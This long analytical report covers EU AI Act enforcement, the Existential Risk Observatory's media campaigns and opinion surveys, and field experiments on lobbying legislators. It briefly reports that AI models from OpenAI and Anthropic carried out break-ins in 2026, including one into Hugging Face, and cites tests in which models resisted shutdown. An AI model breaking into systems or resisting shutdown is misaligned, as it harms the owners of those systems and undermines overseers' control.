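The Act's duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. According to Mondaq, they came in two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation, the subject of the quarrel in 2025. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

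A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers and had announced no findings, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen said the EU had the tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. By December the Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, but it is not known to have fined any developer under the model rules.

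Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the loophole in the rule on outside testing matters now. The AI Office has to decide how much evidence to require when a developer claims that a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. If the Office accepts such claims on little evidence, Microsoft will have got most of what it asked for in April 2025.

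## The Existential Risk Observatory: news coverage and public opinion

The Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation in Amsterdam, tries to change public opinion on existential risk. Otto Barten, a physicist who had started and sold a smart-charging company for electric cars, founded it in May 2021, initially without outside funding. In Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?*, a translated Dutch article from 2023, he traced the idea to a talk on human extinction that he saw in 2014. He had been surprised to find no public debate on the subject.

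Barten's strategy is to use opinion articles, interviews and debates to make more people aware that AI could cause human extinction, in the hope that this gives politicians a reason to act. In a late 2024 appeal to donors, he blamed low awareness for the failure of laws such as California's SB 1047. That bill is an awkward example, because the state's legislators had already passed it when the governor vetoed it.

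### Op-eds and debates

At first the Observatory measured its success by the number of articles about existential risk in the Dutch press, which it wanted to raise by 25%. In 2021 national newspapers printed seven articles about existential risk and AI without its help. The Observatory added two op-eds, one in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in Het Parool. That was a 29% increase, but the base was so small that each additional article raised the total by 14%.

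The Existential Risk Observatory put the two newspapers' combined readership at 1.2 million. It also cited research that 15–20% of people change their opinion after reading an op-ed, and that about half of these changes last. By these figures, the two articles would have permanently changed the minds of 90,000 to 120,000 people. The true number must be far smaller, since most newspaper readers skip most of the opinion page.

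The effect on journalists is more believable. By 2022 a leading columnist had written about AI and extinction, and another journalist had proposed a public debate. The founders concluded that most persuasion happens in person, and held a drinks evening where journalists could meet people working on the risks.

The Observatory then turned to foreign media. By late 2024 it had published four articles in TIME and about 20 other pieces in two years. It had also held four debates that brought experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with journalists and MPs. Barten told donors that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten smaller ones, and that an event cost about $20,000. He had enough money for five months. The Observatory was still working in the second half of 2026, though its LinkedIn page lists only two to ten employees.

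### Surveys before and after reading

The Observatory has tested its own method more openly than most advocacy groups in Europe. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis surveyed 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. She recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read one news article or watched one video about AI and extinction, and 50 people saw each of the ten items.

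Before and afterwards, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. On average, 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

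The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. According to its *AI x-risk in the news*, awareness rose in 52% of those who read an article in The Economist and in about 30% of those who saw either of two Fox News items. A TIME article calling for a shutdown of AI development raised people's estimate of the danger by 11 percentage points. Barten's own TIME article raised it by about four points, the joint lowest increase.

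The Existential Risk Observatory also asked about a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if companies did not do so voluntarily rose from 22% before reading about the end of humanity to 35% minutes afterwards.

These surveys have no control group, so they cannot show whether the coverage persuaded people or only reminded them of AI. Someone who has just read about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction. Participants could also guess which answer the researchers hoped for. With only 50 people per item, the margin of error on each result is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so most of the differences between news outlets may be chance. A commenter also pointed out that Prolific's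 users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden.

Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted and relied on earlier research for the estimate that about half of such effects persist. Barten later told donors that 34% to 50% of readers newly connect AI with extinction and that about half of the effect remains. The claim that half remains seems to come from the same estimate.

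The Observatory's other data give a reason to doubt that articles work this well outside a survey. Since December 2022 it has asked samples of about 300 Americans the question about three causes of extinction, without showing them anything first. The share who named AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It was 34% in the second half of 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

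Between April 2023 and April 2024, newspapers around the world covered the statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley Park summit, yet the share rose by only three points, which could be chance. If one article convinced 40% of its readers and half of those stayed convinced, the rise should have been much larger, unless very few Americans read such articles to the end. The Observatory suggests that the jump in 2026 was caused by rapid progress in AI and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also warns that the 34% means little by itself, because some participants do not take the questions seriously.

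### Newer experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zürich, ran the kind of experiment that the Observatory's surveys lacked. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes three studies with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Those who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Headlines are shorter than the Observatory's articles, but an effect this small suggests that the Observatory's 40% figure is too high.

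The experiment mainly tested the complaint, made by AlgorithmWatch and others, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one study, the catastrophe headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the effect disappeared in the next. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

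In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

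Forced choices of this kind rank messages but do not show whether any of them would persuade a person to sign anything. Three sentences per theme is also a small sample. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better line about extinction might have raised the average for that theme. Still, the result is bad news for the Observatory, whose subject performed worst.

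People who already take an interest respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts superintelligence will kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. The 15 who knew little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs slightly. The study had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and an audience that starts at 51% is very different from the public. Still, the event resembled the Observatory's debates, and if newcomers change their views most, Barten should care more about who attends than how famous the panel is.

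The most useful finding for campaigners came from American focus groups held in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the famous names with the story of how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified and stopped treating catastrophe as science fiction. The groups were small, each round had different participants, and Engagious gives no figures. But the result suggests that lists of eminent signatories, which work well on British politicians, may work less well on voters.

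Engagious also found that participants supported specific rules, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This is evidence against the theory that people must be aware of extinction risk before they will support regulation.

### Support and salience

Support for regulation is already high in Europe. In the YouGov poll that ControlAI shows to MPs, about four in five Britons wanted an AI regulator. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people each in Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Forty-two percent thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do.

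Europeans view AI at work more favourably. In a 2025 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, more than 60% viewed it positively, although 84% wanted it carefully managed. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, concludes that support for rules depends largely on whether people think the EU's current rules go far enough, and doesn't simply follow party lines.

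But respondents in the five-country survey also put AI low on their list of important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Political scientists call an issue's place on that list its salience. It reflects how much people care about the issue compared with others, whereas support is the side they take when a pollster asks.

In a hypothetical constituency of 100 voters, 80 want an AI regulator and 20 do not. Asked what will decide their vote, 35 name the cost of living, 25 the health service and one names AI. An MP who ignores the 80 risks losing only one vote. If a large local employer opposes the regulator, supporting it may do the MP more harm than that. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that when few voters care about an issue, officials, party leaders and organised interests mostly decide the outcome.

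The Observatory's measure of awareness does not show how much people care about the risk, since someone can name AI as the third most likely cause of extinction and never think of it when voting. Google searches are a rough guide to what people care about, and by this measure the field's best-known efforts did little. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

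They therefore advise campaigning on jobs and children and using the pressure to push for wider rules. But in their own focus groups, although people cared deeply about jobs, they rarely saw losing one as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. Parents' demands for an age limit on chatbots are also not demands for controls on the training of advanced models.

### From Dutch newspapers to the Dutch parliament

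The Netherlands is the best place to look for signs that news coverage changes policy through public opinion, because the Observatory has worked there longest. In early op-eds, the Observatory asked the Dutch government to fund more AI safety research. On 28 March 2023 the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed a motion on research into AI alignment, which means making AI act according to human values. The motion passed unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a debate with the Observatory in which she later took part.

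The order of events is consistent with the Observatory having influenced the motion, but little else supports that. *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) cited a warning from the WRR, the government's scientific council, and came four months after the release of ChatGPT. Barten did not mention the motion when he listed the Observatory's achievements for donors in 2024, though he had every reason to claim it if he could. The unanimous vote also suggests that no party had to give anything up to support the request. A week later, every group in the chamber but one voted for another of Dekker-Abdulaziz's AI motions (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023).

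The better candidate is a petition from June 2023, which Barten started with a colleague, PauseAI's founder and others. Several former party leaders signed it. Marleen Stikker, who directs the technology institute Waag, agreed with 80% of the text but refused to sign because it contained the term "existential risk". The petitioners wanted every ministry to investigate where AI would have a fundamental influence. That September the Volt party proposed a motion for a ministry-by-ministry analysis of AI's impact.

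The prime minister, Mark Rutte, called the idea too bureaucratic. According to *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper by Volt's leader, parliament adopted the motion anyway and a junior minister replied with a general letter. Dassen's account of the motion does not mention the petition, but the two requests are close enough in wording and date that the petition may well have inspired the motion. If it did, the Observatory influenced a parliamentary vote through prominent signatories rather than public opinion.

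The risk of people losing control of autonomous systems came before the Dutch parliament in May 2024. Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) listed it after cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and disinformation in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, and asked for an international AI strategy to counter such systems. The government did not send parliament an international AI strategy until July 2026. By then officials had other sources on the subject. In November 2025, for example, the Clingendael Institute's *From plausible tomorrows to prompt action on AI* (2025) set out scenarios that the think tank had researched for the Dutch intelligence service.

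Dassen's June 2026 paper is the closest any of these politicians has come to the Observatory's position. He describes tests in which AI models resisted being shut down, and wants a non-proliferation treaty for AI modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also shows how little attention AI gets in Dutch politics. By his count, Dutch MPs now propose about 25 motions on AI a year, while they have proposed 916 on asylum since 2022. Of the 69 AI motions he sorted, 40 were mainly about AI's opportunities and eight asked for regulation. The governing parties' coalition agreement mentions AI twice and asylum 31 times.

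AI rose on the Dutch agenda that month because of lost access to American models, not extinction risk. On 12 June Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export control decision, and Dutch users lost access without warning. Four days later Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to take the lead in improving conditions for developing advanced models in Europe, including computing power and talent. The cabinet agreed with the diagnosis. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, a reply to questions from parliament, the junior minister Aerdts (2026) stresses dependence on American suppliers and the need to secure access. The added attention to AI had led the same MP who wanted a non-proliferation treaty to call for more AI development.

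## Field experiments on what moves legislators

Nobody can observe whether Volt would have proposed its motion in the Netherlands without the 2023 petition. Political scientists can get round this problem by studying many politicians at once. They lobby some politicians chosen at random, leave the rest alone and compare what the two groups do. Because the choice is random, the groups should be similar on average in party, opinions and everything else. If the lobbied politicians then support a bill more often, by a margin too large to be due to chance, the lobbying caused the difference.

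A campaign's own record has no such comparison group. ControlAI won over nearly half of the politicians it briefed, but all of them had agreed to a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) explains how records of this kind can overstate or understate an effect. If donors give mostly to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who share their views, donations will seem to win meetings even if they have no effect. If donors give to politicians whose support is in doubt, donations may work well even though the recipients still seem less friendly than other politicians.

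Most of the experiments took place in the United States, which has thousands of state legislators who vote on similar subjects and seldom hear from anyone about most of them.

### Emails about AI

In late 2021 two political scientists and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned six versions of the message (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition, or America's growing competition with China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

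Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information worked about as well. Engagement meant that somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 legislators in the control group engaged, about 13 in every 100 who received a story did. Messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as messages about the economy, in both parties.

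For a click to affect a vote, the legislator still has to read the page, form an opinion and keep it when a party leader or a company argues the opposite. In many offices, an assistant probably did the clicking. In December 2021 the same two researchers and a colleague emailed the legislators again with a survey on AI policy, and only 129 offices, about 2%, answered, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

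*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies, so a story that attracts attention can still reduce support for a policy. None of the AI stories that Schiff and Schiff describe was about extinction or loss of control, so a European safety group can't assume that its own stories would do as well, even at getting clicks.

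Two other results bear on where to lobby. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, which is a reason to approach parliaments early. But they also engaged much more in legislatures with plenty of staff and long sessions, so the politicians who most need outside information seem to have the least time to look at it.

### Briefings that worked

An experiment with Brazilian mayors provides the best evidence that information alone can change what a government does. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained what such letters look like and how much they had raised tax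 payments in earlier trials. Mayors took home a short written summary.

About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. About 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. The town halls' tax officials reported much the same increase as the mayors, so the mayors were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The session had no effect on the use of online procurement, an unrelated policy.

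The 10-point effect is for mayors who attended. The average effect across all invited mayors is about 4 points. The 10-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap, they offend hardly anyone, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without asking a party. The researchers also can't rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

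In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would help in their own town. The officials then saw the result of a real trial and guessed again. On average they moved towards the evidence, and further when the trial was large, but about a quarter did not change their guess. Briefing politicians on superintelligence is harder because this kind of evidence is missing. The presenter in the reminder letter experiment could cite trials showing how well the letters worked. A ControlAI adviser can cite warnings from eminent scientists and laboratory tests of today's models, but has no trial of superintelligence to show them.

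### Lobbying that failed

For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) persuaded three working lobbyists to approach randomly chosen legislators. All three already had good relationships in the legislature they lobbied and wanted the bills to pass.

| Lobbyist | Legislators in the study | Method | What counted as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled veteran who campaigns for other veterans | 81 in a Southern state | Face-to-face briefing | Cosponsoring veterans' bills |
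| Private college's in-house lobbyist | 210 in a Northern state | Two emails per issue, with a one-page research sheet | Tweeting for student aid and building grants |
| The same lobbyist, a year later | 206 in the same state | Email and post | The same |
| President of an association of colleges | 196 in the same state | Email with economic forecasts | Tweeting for student aid |

None of the four experiments found a significant effect. In the first three, the legislators whom the lobbyist targeted supported the bills 1 to 3 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the last, nobody in either group tweeted.

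The two experiments with the college's in-house lobbyist are a weaker test than they appear, because he asked every legislator to tweet, including the control group, and gave the research sheet only to some. The comparison therefore measures what the research added to the request, and a request from a familiar lobbyist may have had some effect on its own. The other two experiments do not have this problem. The association's president did not contact the control group at all. The veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators he drew, in their own offices, without success.

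In the same experiment, a member of the legislature's non-partisan staff gave other legislators the same information about the same bills. Those he briefed were about 4 percentage points more likely to become cosponsors, after the researchers adjusted for two popular bills that happened to fall into his share. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) had already studied staff briefings, and Camp and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with this staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he had briefed about 75 legislators himself for a caucus, each on four bills drawn at random from 16.

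The most likely explanation is trust, because legislators know that even a sincere campaigner has chosen which facts to present. This fits events in Britain, where the prime minister quoted the AI Security Institute's letter rather than the campaigners who had been saying much the same for longer. It suggests that a small group might get more from an hour with a parliament's research service than from an hour with a member, because the researcher's note will reach many members who trust the service. No experiment has tested this on AI policy.

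Camp and colleagues describe two other tests, with mixed results. In one, by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbyists who talked to legislators' staff over dinner raised the legislators' public support by about 12 points, but talking to staff in the capitol did not change legislators' positions. The college experiments were large enough to detect an effect of that size and did not, perhaps because an email is less persuasive than a conversation over dinner. The dinner result may also support the practice of ControlAI's advisers, who learned to accept coffee when an MP offered it.

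The lobbyists in these experiments started work after the bills were written. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more in setting the agenda, or in drafting and amending a bill, but their method could not detect those effects. In Brussels, safety groups and companies spent most of their effort on wording, so a null result on cosponsors is weak evidence about the effect of SaferAI's or Google's work on the code of practice.

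### Access for donors

Kalla and Broockman's own experiment, in the summer of 2013, tested whether congressional offices are more willing to meet people they know are campaign donors. CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It described them as "local campaign donors" in a random third of the emails and as "local constituents" in the rest.

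When the email mentioned donations, 12.5% of offices (8 of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) otherwise. These counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of offices that offered any meeting hardly differed, at 48% and 43%, so mentioning donations mainly led to offers of meetings with more senior people.

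The meetings are not known to have changed any positions. Nine members became cosponsors during the study, in equal proportions in both groups, and Congress never voted on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could not have detected a modest effect on support.

Donors may not enjoy this advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom of information requests to town and city governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Officials answering such requests have a legal duty to respond and no election campaign to fund. European candidates also spend far less on their campaigns than members of Congress, so donations should influence them less. Money can still buy access in Europe in other ways, as the Swiss government's sponsorship packages for the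 Geneva summit show.

### Messages from voters

The largest effects in this research come from ordinary constituents. In New Hampshire, a coalition got citizens to email their state legislators in favour of smoke-free workplaces before a vote. The emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023), a summary of this research by the political scientist who ran the experiment.

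Bergan tested the idea again in Michigan in 2011, using phone calls in support of a bill against bullying in schools (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator. Legislators were assigned 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none in the control group. Those assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the control group, and assigning more calls made no further difference.

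*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies these results to AI safety. According to the post, the New Hampshire legislators received about three emails each, but each of them represents only about 3,000 people. A British MP represents roughly 100,000, so matching New Hampshire's rate of one email per thousand residents would take about 100 emails to each MP, or 65,000 in all. ControlAI's British supporters have sent a little over 10,000, spread over several legislatures, so it isn't surprising that these emails led to few signatures.

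The method may have become less effective since. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that one more email now costs almost nothing to produce, so a large number of emails no longer proves that people care about an issue. Its survey of state legislators found that the number of messages had no effect on their response to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. These results are discouraging for PauseAI's email tool. But the survey records what legislators say they would do, and few would admit to changing their vote because of three emails.

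Politicians also discount people who disagree with them. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked American state and local officials to judge an imaginary letter-writer, and officials rated those with opposing views as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues found a partial remedy in a similar study about the minimum wage. When the writer summarised and cited a study, officials rated the writer's understanding of the issue higher and did not lower their other ratings. Claiming to have read a lot about the issue helped less.

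A group can also survey voters and give their representative the results, instead of asking voters to write. Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, according to their abstract as quoted by Washington Monthly. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI shows MPs a national poll, from which an MP learns less about their own constituents. However, the experiment covered one session in one small state, and most voters have a view on spending proposals.

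Britain has contributed one large experiment, in which People's Vote, the campaign for a second Brexit referendum, tested whether emails could get its supporters to lobby MPs who disagreed with them. In an LSE blog post, the researchers call it the first large published experiment of its kind. A campaign needs voters to write and their messages to influence legislators. This experiment covers only the first step, and Bergan's results cover the second.

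### Protests on television

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested how 269 Belgian politicians responded to protests, and is one of the few such experiments on European officeholders. The politicians watched news reports that the researchers had altered. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, some reports showed about 500 marchers and others more than 5,000. The marchers either carried banners with a single message or voiced various grievances, and either walked peacefully with their children or broke windows and fought with the police.

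In the Belgian study, a protest's size and unity did most to change the politicians' opinions. PauseAI gained size but lost unity by allying with Pull the Plug. Even its largest march, with about 1,000 people at most, was closer in size to the study's small protest than to its large one.

The experiment recorded politicians' opinions after a short film, which they may later forget. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or take up the issue inside their own party, and sets out to compare how different kinds of protest prompt these reactions. If so, the eight members of the European Parliament who came to PauseAI's conference may have made policy change more likely than the hundred people outside did.

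### How many votes in a parliament of 650?

Even an effect of 10 or 12 percentage points yields few votes if a campaign reaches few members. The table multiplies the number of members reached by the effect on each one for a parliament of 650, the size of the House of Commons.

| Method | Members reached | Effect, in percentage points | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite everyone to a briefing, and 38% attend, as in Brazil | 246 | 10 | 25 |
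| Invite everyone, and a tenth attend, roughly as in Britain | 65 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| Get voters to ring 100 members, as in Michigan | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Send an outside lobbyist to 65 members, as in the American null results | 65 | 0 | 0 |

If the government has 400 members and opposes the bill, and the other 250 members support it, 76 government members would have to switch sides for it to pass, 326 to 324. Even with the Brazilian turnout, only 25 would switch, and the bill would lose 275 to 375. The uncertainty range around Hjort and colleagues' estimate runs from no extra supporters to about 50, so even the top of the range falls short of the 76 needed.

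The same handful of votes can decide a closer contest. In a free vote, where parties give no instructions, six converts would carry an amendment that was going to lose by 330 to 320. In a committee of 17 that splits nine to eight, one convert is enough. If a government has a majority of 20, 11 rebels can defeat it, and ministers who count 11 worried backbenchers often offer a concession before the vote.

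An extra half-dozen supporters can put a question on the agenda before there is any vote. ControlAI found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. Alex Sobel needed only 11 co-sponsors for his shutdown clause, although the clause failed.

*Writing Your Representatives* makes a similar calculation for the United States, based on how close past votes were. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. At the value it puts on volunteers' time, the median cost of changing the outcome of one vote in Congress is $58 million. These figures rest on two experiments, each on a single bill, and the post deliberately uses smaller effects than the experiments found.

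Not all the published effects can be as large as they look. Camp and colleagues mention what statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, newspapers, donors, lobbyists and constituents cannot each have a large, steady and independent influence on the same vote, just as a pond cannot hold many big piranhas without some eating the others. Legislators must be ignoring most of these pressures most of the time. Experiments with striking results are also easier to publish, so the true average effect is probably lower than the published average.

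### Party discipline in Europe

The calculation for 650 members assumes that each is free to decide how to vote, as New Hampshire state legislators more or less are. In most European parliaments, party managers tell members how to vote and nearly all obey. A minister in Britain who votes against the government has to resign. An email from a constituent may change what an MP thinks without changing the vote, in which case the 12-point effect Bergan found would shrink to almost nothing on a government bill.

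Party discipline also changes whom campaigners most need to convince. If a party votes as a block, convincing the minister, the party's technology spokesperson or one of a few advisers is worth as much as convincing dozens of backbenchers. The Brazilian experiment probably applies better to these people than the American ones do, since a mayor, like a minister, can adopt a policy without holding a vote. A European civil servant who can order a small, cheap change, such as a form for reporting AI incidents, is in much the same position as a mayor who can adopt a reminder letter, but people with this kind of authority are harder to meet.

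American results should apply better to the European Parliament than to the House of Commons, because MEPs can rebel without bringing down a government, though most still vote with their political group.

*Information, politicization, and reputation* (Stevens and Willems, 2024) is an observational study of influence on the European Commission's agenda, covering 158 interest groups and 65 policy issues. Groups that stressed how much support they had did better than groups that stressed their expertise, though how much better depended on how prominent the issue was and how many other groups had mobilised. This may help to explain why companies sometimes lose in Brussels despite their numbers, since a company can supply experts more easily than it can show that the public agrees with it. The ban on sexual deepfakes is one case where public anger counted for more than expertise. But a group with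 a popular cause will naturally talk about its popularity, and might have won whatever it talked about, a problem that experiments avoid.

### A new and technical issue

Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on issues that are prominent and divide the parties. AI was neither prominent nor divisive when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails. Jacobson and colleagues studied early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and found that the parties often cooperated. Neither party was yet closely associated with the issue, and both deferred to neutral experts, especially academics. Advocates could present AI as an insurance or education issue, depending on which caused the least trouble, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping.

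The opportunity then narrowed as AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators who had readily agreed to study the technology disagreed over binding rules. The same may be happening in European parliaments. ControlAI's mild statement won signatures across the parties, but its stronger demand for a ban won fewer. AI is also far more prominent after the break-ins and resignations of 2026 than it was when the American researchers sent their emails, so an effect measured in 2021 is more likely to overstate than understate what the same message would do now.

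Politicians are probably more willing to listen on technical subjects, but less able to judge what they hear. Legislators without a view can easily be persuaded by whichever side they meet next. None of the experiments described here tested how long a legislator's new position lasts once the other side has met them. On AI, how long a position lasts may matter more than the first impression, because industry gets far more meetings than campaigners do.

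A European group could run its own experiment for very little money. ControlAI has one employee in Germany, who has to leave most of the 630 members of the Bundestag until later anyway. If the employee chose at random which 315 to email first, a tenth accepted a briefing and half of those signed, about 15 members would have signed before the rest were approached. If only two or three of the rest had signed by then, the briefings would have caused most of the first group's signatures. But ControlAI asks its supporters to introduce their colleagues, and some of those colleagues would be in the other half. The better the campaign spread by word of mouth, the less effective its briefings would appear. ControlAI could reduce the problem by choosing at random between the parliaments of the German states instead, since members seldom meet colleagues from another state, but with only 16 parliaments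 it could reliably detect only a very large effect.
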